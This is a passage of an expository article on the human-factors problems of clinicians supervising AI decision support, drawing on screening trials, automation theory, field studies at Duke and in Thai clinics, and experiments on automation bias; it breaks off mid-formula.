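# Human-factors problems of supervising AI decision support in clinical care

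## What clinical decision support does and what supervising it involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, risk estimate, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Some of it follows rules that people wrote, such as a prescribing system that warns of a drug allergy. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, which derives rules from a large set of past cases. Most decision support leaves the decision with a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and manufacturers, regulators and hospitals count on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, examined such supervision in cockpits and industrial control rooms long before machine learning reached the clinic, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

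The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale is one of the few public registers of such software. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on it up to June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. These figures do not measure how many hospitals use each product. About a quarter of the entries are for scanners, ultrasound machines and other imaging equipment, where users may notice the AI less than they would notice a separate program. For example, a radiologist who does not know that software has smoothed an image has no reason to consider what the smoothing removed.

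### Four kinds of output

The most familiar output is a mark on an image, such as an outline around a suspicious patch on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or a box around a possible polyp on live colonoscopy video. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (2026) sorts 1,357 entries from the American list by function, and 57.5% of them fall under image and signal interpretation.

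Decision support and prediction account for another 28.0%. A risk score is a numerical estimate of the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert combines such a score, or a simple rule, with a threshold and shows a message on someone's screen when the patient's data cross that threshold.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* illustrates treatment suggestions with software that uses health records and patients' own reports to estimate how different breast cancer therapies would turn out for a particular patient.

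Large language models (LLMs) generate written advice in answer to a clinician's question. Access to an accurate model does not necessarily make the clinician more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without the LLM GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%.

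How a clinician can check an output depends on the kind of output. A radiologist checks a mark on an image by looking at the tissue under it. A nurse or doctor at the bedside can't recompute a risk score that combines dozens of measurements, and can only judge whether the score fits the patient. A paragraph of advice may contain ten statements that each need to be checked.

### When the clinician meets the output

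*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes two arrangements by when the radiologist sees the software's results. With a "concurrent reader", the results are on screen while the radiologist interprets the scan. With a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan alone before switching the software on. In several studies of chest scans, the concurrent arrangement was quicker but its results were very slightly worse, though many of those studies compared only one task. The second-reader arrangement is slower, but it lets the radiologist form an independent opinion to compare with the software's output.

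Breast screening has added two more arrangements. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and software can take over some of that reading.

One way is sorting, or triage, in which the software's score determines who reads an examination. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard double reading, used a limited version. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two radiologists read those scored 10, and the software's marks appeared on screen only for scores of 8 or higher. In schemes that go further, the software clears the lowest-scoring examinations with no human reader, and in some it also recalls the highest-scoring women for more tests without human review.

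Software can also serve as one of the two readers in breast screening. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) compares two versions of this arrangement. In one, the software's result counts as the second reading whenever it matches the first radiologist's decision on whether to recall the woman. In the other, it counts only when both results are "no recall". In both versions, any disagreement goes to a second radiologist.

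These arrangements leave different gaps in supervision. No one supervises an examination that software clears alone. Where software acts as a separate reader, another human reviews the examination only if the software and the radiologist disagree, so a cancer that both missed gets no further review. Where software marks the images on screen, the radiologist looks at every image but can already see what the software flagged.

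Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Sorting found about as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and cut recalls by 11%. Using software as a separate reader also found about as many cancers (ratio 0.98), but its effect on recalls varied widely. Only two studies tested marks shown during reading, too few to draw conclusions. The pooled figures have a serious weakness for questions about supervision, because nine of the 13 studies were simulations that combined the software's scores for stored mammograms with verdicts radiologists had given earlier without AI. Such simulations cannot show whether radiologists look more or less carefully when software is also reading.

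### Measuring accuracy

Four quantities recur in almost every study of these systems. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease.

MASAI supplies real numbers. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, another 1.55 per 1,000 came to light between screening rounds, and specificity was 98.5%. For 10,000 women, after rounding, that gives these counts:

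| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for tests | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Specificity is 9,771 out of 9,920, or 98.5%. Positive predictive value is 64 out of 213, or 30%, so about seven in ten recalled women do not have cancer despite the high specificity. These figures describe the software and radiologists together, and the software alone might do better or worse.

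The low predictive value comes from the low prevalence, as the formula makes plain:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, positive predictive value would rise to 86% in a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, it would fall to 5%, or 19 false alarms for every true one. A clinician who has learned how much to trust the alarms on one ward can therefore misjudge them badly on another ward that uses identical software.

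The "Not recalled" row of the table matters just as much to a supervisor. Of the women the readers did not recall, 99.8% had no cancer. Anyone checking those results one by one would have to go through roughly 600 to find one missed cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off, which someone else sets before the radiologist uses the system. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, software replaced the second radiologist at two cut-offs. At one, the screening programme found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 3.36% of women; at the stricter one, it found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%.

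### Stages and levels of automation

Software can automate different parts of a task, each to a different degree. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the standard scheme for describing this. It divides a task into four stages based on how people process information.

- **Information acquisition** is the gathering and presenting of data. Software that removes noise from an MRI scan works here.
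- **Information analysis** draws something new from the data without reaching a verdict, as when a program measures how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.
- **Decision selection** produces the verdict or picks the option. A program that reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an electrocardiogram has reached this stage, and so has one that marks a probable tumour.
- **Action implementation** carries the decision out. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a lethal rhythm.

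At each stage, the level of automation can range from none to complete on the scheme's ten-step scale. At low levels, the computer offers a set of options or suggests one. At middle levels, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the top level, it acts without telling anyone. At higher levels, the person sees less of what is going on, and there is more opportunity for automation surprise, in which a system does something its user did not expect or fails to do something the user expected.

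A single product can automate different decisions to different degrees. The MASAI software determined by itself how many radiologists would read an examination, which is a high level of automation, but for nearly all women it only advised on whether to recall them. Sánchez describes a system for diabetic eye disease that automates diagnosis further. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it gave results without a specialist checking the images, while doctors remained responsible for treatment. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

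American billing rules use a coarser scale. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains its three categories, assistive, augmentative and autonomous, which depend on how much work the machine does relative to the physician. An assistive service only detects relevant data. The physician still has to interpret the data, and by this definition the service does not reduce the physician's work.

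### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what automation leaves to people, is about industrial plants. Bainbridge starts with an engineer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and they include taking over when the automatic system fails.

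A takeover happens when something has gone wrong, so it calls for unusual actions and more than average skill. But skill needs practice, and the automatic system now does the work that provided it. Bainbridge applied this to both manual and cognitive skills. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few actions, but after a long period of monitoring may overshoot and make it oscillate. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to a sudden failure has no time to do this.

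Bainbridge argued that watching for failures is harder than it looks, for two reasons. First, people detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Second, the plant installed the computer because it makes the decision better than the operator, so the operator has no better standard by which to judge its decisions and can ask only whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the largest investment in operator training.

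A radiologist who reads every scan with the software's marks on screen is still practising, at least on paper, quite unlike an operator watching dials. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly where software clears the easy examinations and passes on the doubtful ones. Radiologists also get slower feedback than chemical plant operators in manual control, who often see within seconds that they have made a mistake. A radiologist may learn of a missed cancer years later or never. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's experiments and industrial experience, and did not test whether clinicians lose skill, or deskill, when software does part of their work.

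She also saw that checking adds work. In one study she cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, an autopilot made control worse on a simple task but better in a busy cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps when the workload is high. The effect of AI also varies in mammography. According to the European thoracic imaging guide, it shortens the reading of normal cases and slightly lengthens the reading of abnormal ones.

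### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A supervisor who rejects every output is as little use as one who accepts them all. The absence of an alert also counts as an output here, since it implies that there is nothing to flag.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a correct output goes unused |
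| **AI is wrong** | Error of commission (acting on a wrong output) or error of omission (missing a problem the system did not point out) | Appropriate reliance |

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error of commission involving a machine much simpler than AI. A nurse fetching a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet noticed that the cabinet's screen didn't match the patient's medication record, and assumed the screen was correct. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an error of omission, in which the prescribing software gives no alert and the prescriber overlooks a dangerous order that the software should have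 caught.

Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, is one explanation for such errors. It fits the nurse's case well because the contradicting record was in plain view. But a clinician can follow a wrong output without bias if all the evidence available at the time supported it. Alberdi et al. (2009) make a related objection to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it suggests a single fault in the user and so leads hospitals towards retraining, which does not address every cause of a missed problem. Another possible explanation is complacency, which means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes require. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute it to other tasks competing for the user's attention.

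To separate the software's influence from the clinician's own mistakes, researchers need to know what the clinician thought beforehand. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, therefore count "negative consultations", cases in which a correct first opinion gives way to wrong advice. When the judgement is a number, accepting and rejecting become a matter of degree, and the usual measure is the weight of advice:

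weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the pathologist adopted it outright. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. Whether either figure is too high or too low depends on how accurate the adviser is.

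That dependence makes the two-by-two table hard to use in practice. A researcher can fill it in once the true diagnosis is known, but a clinician at work does not know which row the case belongs to. If the software is usually right, someone who accepts every output unread will be in the "appropriate" cell most of the time. Sánchez therefore describes good reliance as a way of working in which the clinician forms a hypothesis before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. In the opposite pattern, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. He presents the two patterns as ends of a continuum. No study has yet shown that either way of working changes patient outcomes.

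## How clinicians' work changes when a system is introduced

Accepting or rejecting an output takes a few seconds in an experiment, but on a ward it may require someone to read a chart, find a busy colleague, explain a score and record what the colleague decided. Researchers learn about this work by watching and interviewing staff after a system goes live. Such studies usually cover a few sites and seldom measure what happens to patients, so they are better evidence of how work changes than of whether care improves.

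### A sepsis warning at Duke

Emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina have no single test that confirms sepsis. The laboratory updates blood culture results at 24 and 48 hours, and sepsis can kill sooner. One clinician told the anthropologist Elish that diagnosis often came down to "gut instinct" (*The Stakes of Uncertainty*, 2018). Duke had already tried an automatic early-warning score that alerted the patient's nurse, but nurses dismissed 63.4% of the alerts.

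The Duke Institute for Health Innovation launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Every hour, its machine-learning model estimates each emergency patient's chance of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. The estimates appear as coloured cards on a tablet. A rapid response nurse, who usually helps when patients elsewhere in the hospital deteriorate, monitors the cards remotely. The nurse phones the senior emergency physician about patients with a red card (high risk) or a black card (already meeting the definition).

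For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. One nurse described a typical call about a high-risk patient who had come in with a cough. Before Sepsis Watch, his treatment for sepsis would have depended mainly on whether the emergency team suspected it. With Sepsis Watch, his card led to a series of new tasks.

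Nurses had to interpret the score before phoning anyone. The score came without an explanation, so they checked the patient's record for the complaint, history, test results and drugs, and especially for notes from staff who had seen the patient. Some felt uneasy judging a patient on so little information and waited for more results. The model performed well within the first hour of a visit, so waiting reduced some of the early warning it was meant to provide.

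Nurses planned their calls. They grouped patients by area of the department to make fewer calls, and avoided calling during shift changes. They asked whether it was a good moment, then mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had done some work on the case. If the physician was resuscitating someone, a nurse might wait an hour or two for an answer.

Physicians sometimes asked why the patient was high risk, but the nurse could not tell them. Staff formed their own theories about the system. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article on the project, one nurse wrongly thought it searched the record for keywords. A doctor told coworkers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The project's leaders changed their training and documentation after hearing from the nurses.

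When a physician disagreed with the alert, the nurse usually deferred to the physician. "I don't actually see the patients themselves," one nurse explained. The nurse then recorded whether the patient would start the standard set of sepsis tests and treatments (the "bundle"), be kept under watch, or be screened out. Physicians found these categories confusing at first. If the patient started the bundle, the nurse checked that staff ordered and completed each item, and phoned again if they had not.

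The emergency physicians also had more to do. They had to break off from other patients to answer calls, then find the resident and the bedside nurse to pass the message on. One complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a call followed an hour later. He suspected that the model was reacting to the order, in which case the call was based on his own concern about infection.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call much of what the nurses did "repair work". The system had disrupted relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses repaired them through tact and careful timing. Duke's designers had planned the phone calls and trained the nurses for them, but the nurses worked out how to make the calls tolerable. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work. A hospital that bought the model without providing for the nurses' time would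 have only part of what Duke used.

The interviews also contain evidence in the system's favour. Physicians said they were likely to ignore pop-up alerts in the record, whereas a phone call got their attention. Several nurses enjoyed the investigative work and preferred it to their usual unit duties. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose physicians had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, which removed some of the least useful interruptions. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says the hospital has doubled its performance on the three-hour sepsis bundle since the launch. That before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of having a nurse chase unfinished orders.

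Sandhu and colleagues had reasons to see the project favourably, which makes the complaints they reported more striking than the praise. Several of the researchers were named inventors of the model, and four of the 15 people they interviewed had helped to develop the programme.

### Radiologists faced with unexplained marks

Duke placed a nurse between the software and the physician, but radiologists usually see the output themselves. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied what radiologists do with it in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, with and without AI, and conducted 33 interviews.

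Three departments used AI tools built on neural networks. One tool circled possible nodules on chest scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated a child's skeletal maturity, or "bone age", from a hand X-ray. None of the tools explained its results. All three departments used their tool as a second reader, which added a step after the radiologist's complete reading. In each department, the tool's output differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed. On chest scans and mammograms, the tool had usually marked something the radiologist had not.

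Chest radiologists investigated their disagreements with the AI by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through neighbouring slices to see whether it was a blood vessel, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". One radiologist considered three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When a technical fault made the results unavailable, another radiologist put the case aside, phoned a technician and reluctantly finished without them.

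Breast radiologists faced the same kind of disagreement and mostly dismissed it after a brief look. Each read over 100 patients' images a day, spending under three minutes on each patient. Years of checking marks on harmless tissue had convinced them that the tool had little to offer, and one called it "just another step for me to do". They also didn't change their minds about an area they found worrying when the tool had not marked it.

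The bone-age tool entered its estimate in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. Its estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases. When it did not, some radiologists began to doubt themselves and speculated about whether the software gave more weight to the wrist or the fingers, but they had no way to find out. In both the breast and the bone-age departments, radiologists either ignored the output or accepted it without much thought, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "unengaged augmentation".

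Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to interrogation, but the departments differed in other ways that could explain it. Radiologists can examine a mark on a chest scan using hundreds of thin slices and several contrast settings, while a bone-age X-ray is a single picture. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule behind a rib, and a circle on the image directly helps them avoid that. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether a visible abnormality was malignant, and a mark alone helps less with that decision. It is also unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong, because the researchers did not have long-term results for the patients. The dismissed marks may have included missed cancers, or dismissing them may have been a sensible use of three minutes.

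### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

In Thailand, nurses had to adapt their work before a deep learning system would produce any result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Beede writes that the visits took place over eight months (*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020). She worked for Google, which had developed the system.

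Before the tool arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but could not grade its severity. They emailed normal-looking images to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. The longest wait for a confirmed diagnosis was 10 weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The tool could return a result in 10 minutes.

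The software assessed a patient's eyes only if it accepted the photograph. The developers had set it to reject poor images, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *MIT Technology Review* (2020) reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses spent time retaking or editing these, sometimes without success. Under the original protocol, a patient without a usable image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed the eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the images had to go to a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

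The research team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it also gave specialists back part of the work the software was supposed to take over.

When patients' photographs were good enough, the tool reduced work and shortened waits. Nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the software about as good as retina specialists. Of the patients the software flagged, 79% had the disease, compared with 76% of those the specialists flagged. The study also concluded that screening programmes must take local conditions and workflow into account. The clinics' difficulties came largely from photography, bandwidth and referral rules,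 which a more accurate diagnosis would not have fixed.

### From doing the work to reviewing it

A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a general shift in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Clinicians who once made a diagnosis or wrote a message now decide whether to accept, reject or revise one that software has produced. The agency doubts that people are reliable reviewers, based on psychology and research into other kinds of automation. For example, people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, so a doctor who approves notes drafted by software may remember less about the patient than one who writes them.

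Clinicians' roles changed less in some of the field studies. Urbanside's radiologists still made every diagnosis and then reviewed the tool's. Duke's emergency physicians still diagnosed sepsis, while a nurse took on reviewing the system's output. The agency's description fits best where the clinician starts from the system's output.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system designed to make reviewing easier. The system displays a patient's estimated risk over time, the measurements that most influenced the estimate, a comparison with similar patients and a recommendation written by an LLM. Of the sixteen clinicians who took part, the kidney specialists assessed patients with end-stage kidney disease and the obstetricians assessed the risk of premature birth. Each clinician worked through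 cases with and without the system, and the researchers varied the order.

With the system, the clinicians rated their mental workload lower (p = 0.023) and their confidence higher (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. Total time did not differ significantly, though senior clinicians took slightly longer with the system. They examined more of the underlying data to look for flaws in the system's reasoning, a practice Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification". Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used its layout to organise their own analysis.

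Zhu and colleagues see the juniors' behaviour as healthy support for people still learning. It could also mean that the clinicians least able to spot a mistake checked the least, and we cannot tell which from the number of interactions. The rise in confidence is also a mixed result, since accuracy did not rise with it. The team that built the system ran the study, in arranged sessions with few participants, so it provides little evidence of how juniors or seniors would behave late in a busy clinic.

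### Where the time goes

The time a tool saves is the time the task takes without it minus the time spent reviewing its output. A clinician who repeats the whole task as a check saves nothing. The tool saves time when checking is quicker than the original work, such as looking at one marked spot instead of searching a whole lung, or when checking is incomplete. The AHRQ brief notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

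At Urbanside the tools could not save reading time, because radiologists had already finished reading when they consulted them. Spending one extra minute interrogating the tool's results for each of 100 mammography patients would have added an hour and 40 minutes to a breast radiologist's day. Chest radiologists accepted the extra time because they thought the results were worth it. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the lower workload did not lead to faster work, perhaps partly because the seniors did additional checking. Other arrangements do remove work, as in the MASAI breast-screening trial, where software relieved radiologists of a second reading for most women.

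The studies at Duke, Urbanside and the Thai clinics did not track whether hospitals and clinics used any time saved to check more carefully or to see more patients. The pressures they describe favour seeing more patients. Urbanside's radiologists felt strong pressure to work quickly, and nobody had set aside time for examining AI results. Duke did set aside time, by making the review of alerts part of a nurse's job.

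Accounts of nursing in 2026 disagree about how much has changed. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, argue that AI is reorganising nurses' work and exposing them and their patients to serious risks. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation that aims to change policy and describes its work with healthcare unions in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*. They compiled their list of AI tools from industry and news sources, focus groups with nurses, and workshop feedback. The report opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who encounters at least eight kinds of AI in a 12-hour shift. An alert from a remote nurse interrupts her while she is with one patient, and she later corrects AI-written summaries and orders for another. Her story illustrates how small tasks from separate products can accumulate for one nurse, but because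 she is a composite character, it is not evidence of how many nurses work this way.

McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 American nurses, describes AI as mostly an add-on that has left the basics of care largely unchanged. Nearly 65% of the nurses said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier. McKinsey concludes that hospitals should redesign nursing work from end to end, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because consultancies sell such projects. Its description of AI as an add-on is compatible with the account that AI creates more work, since a tool can leave the old tasks in place and add a screen to check.

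Some of the added information may be worth the effort. Interviewed in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise warned that tools developed without nurses could make their work more burdensome. He was more hopeful about sepsis models, and described a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours, though no single reading before the last would alarm anyone. A model can connect that rise with a nurse's written notes and an infection years earlier. A person would need a long search through the record to do the same.

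### Who can reject an output

Supervising a system requires the knowledge to doubt its output and the authority to act on that doubt. Urbanside's radiologists had both. They could overrule any mark, and they knew they remained responsible for the diagnosis.

At Duke, the nurse saw the score and had studied the chart, while the physician had seen the patient and made the decision. A nurse who thought a physician was wrong to dismiss an alert had little standing to argue, since the nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital and many of the physicians did not know them. Physicians had the authority to reject an alert but did not always feel free to do so. Nurses reported that, early on, some physicians feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

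In a survey by the union National Nurses United, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (reported in Advisory Board, 2024). Nurses with grievances may have been more likely to respond. A nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to disregard it, but the uncorrected score stays in the record, where colleagues who have never met the patient may act on it.

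The Thai nurses hoped the software would give them more authority. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of eye photographs, and they wanted to use the software's results as proof that they had been right. "They don't believe us," one said. The results would help a nurse when the software agreed with her, but when it rejected a photograph of an eye she considered healthy, the original protocol still sent the patient to a specialist.

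## Following advice that is wrong

Clinicians may accept a wrong output even when they have the knowledge and authority to reject it. Many electrocardiographs print a computer's diagnosis beside the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Although clinicians could read the tracing themselves, they accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent clots.

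Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gathered the early evidence on such errors of commission in a 2012 systematic review. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies in that review found that wrong advice overturned a correct first opinion in 6% to 11% of cases. Most of the studies concerned a choice between fixed options and did not involve images, and they did not examine how time pressure or experience affects the result. Later experiments have addressed some of these gaps.

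### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

Doctors typically ask for a colleague's opinion after reviewing the case themselves, but software often displays its advice before they have formed their own view. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that early advice can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The doctor may then look for features that fit the suggested diagnosis instead of examining the whole image critically.

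Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an anchor influenced 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. After a two-week break, the participants assessed the same images again with a working AI system's estimates on screen.

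In the researchers' statistical model, a participant's final estimate shifted by 0.55 percentage points for each one-point difference in their own earlier estimate, and by 0.44 points for each one-point difference in the AI's. The experts therefore gave the software nearly as much weight as their own judgement, which would be sensible if the software were accurate. They also moved towards its estimate when that estimate was poor, though less strongly.

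Advice can also reduce how much people check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software gave no warnings, for three it warned correctly, and for three it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them in the built-in drug reference.

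| Decision support | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The right-hand column shows the errors of commission. A false warning made students almost nine times as likely to withhold a medicine the patient needed. The warning appeared only after the student had entered the order, so wrong advice can do harm even when it arrives late.

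*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) further analyzed the same experiment, using the system's record of when students opened the drug reference. Among students who opened it, those without decision support spent 34% of their time reading it. The share was 18% with correct support and 27% with wrong support. Students who obeyed a false warning spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for students who made no such error.

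Of the students who opened the reference entry for the medicine that had triggered a false warning, 45.9% still left the medicine out, although the entry contradicted the warning. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing", but some students may have understood the entry and decided that leaving out a drug was the safer mistake. Researchers can't tell from the log which explanation is correct.

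Accepting advice usually takes less effort than checking it. A student could follow a warning by removing the drug, but had to give a reason to override it. Checking the warning properly also meant reading the drug's entry. Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. When mistakes are rare, nearly every check will also seem like wasted effort.

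The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half the images. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the participant's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A countdown differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

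Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor longer medicine lists made students more likely to follow wrong advice. The longer lists also barely increased the number of dangerous medicines that students missed without decision support, so the task may not have been hard enough to test whether difficulty makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Gains and losses in the pathology experiment

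Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI changed a decision that would matter to a patient. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the software. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

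Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. With the AI's help, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because a large improvement far from the threshold changes no decision, while a small error near it can. For example, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% is much closer but still sends the sample for sequencing. If the truth is 26%, moving from 27% to 24% adds only one point of error but puts the expert on the wrong side of the threshold.

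The 38 losses are about 7% of all assessments, in line with the range from Goddard's review. That figure understates how often people follow wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was on the right side of the threshold and could not have misled anyone. It may also overstate the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without AI, and experts who judge the same image twice sometimes disagree with themselves, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

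There were 19 losses with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, though 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps determine whether a woman needs further tests. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but there was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

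Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

A short formula turns such figures into an overall result:

team accuracy = a × A1 + (1 − a) × A0

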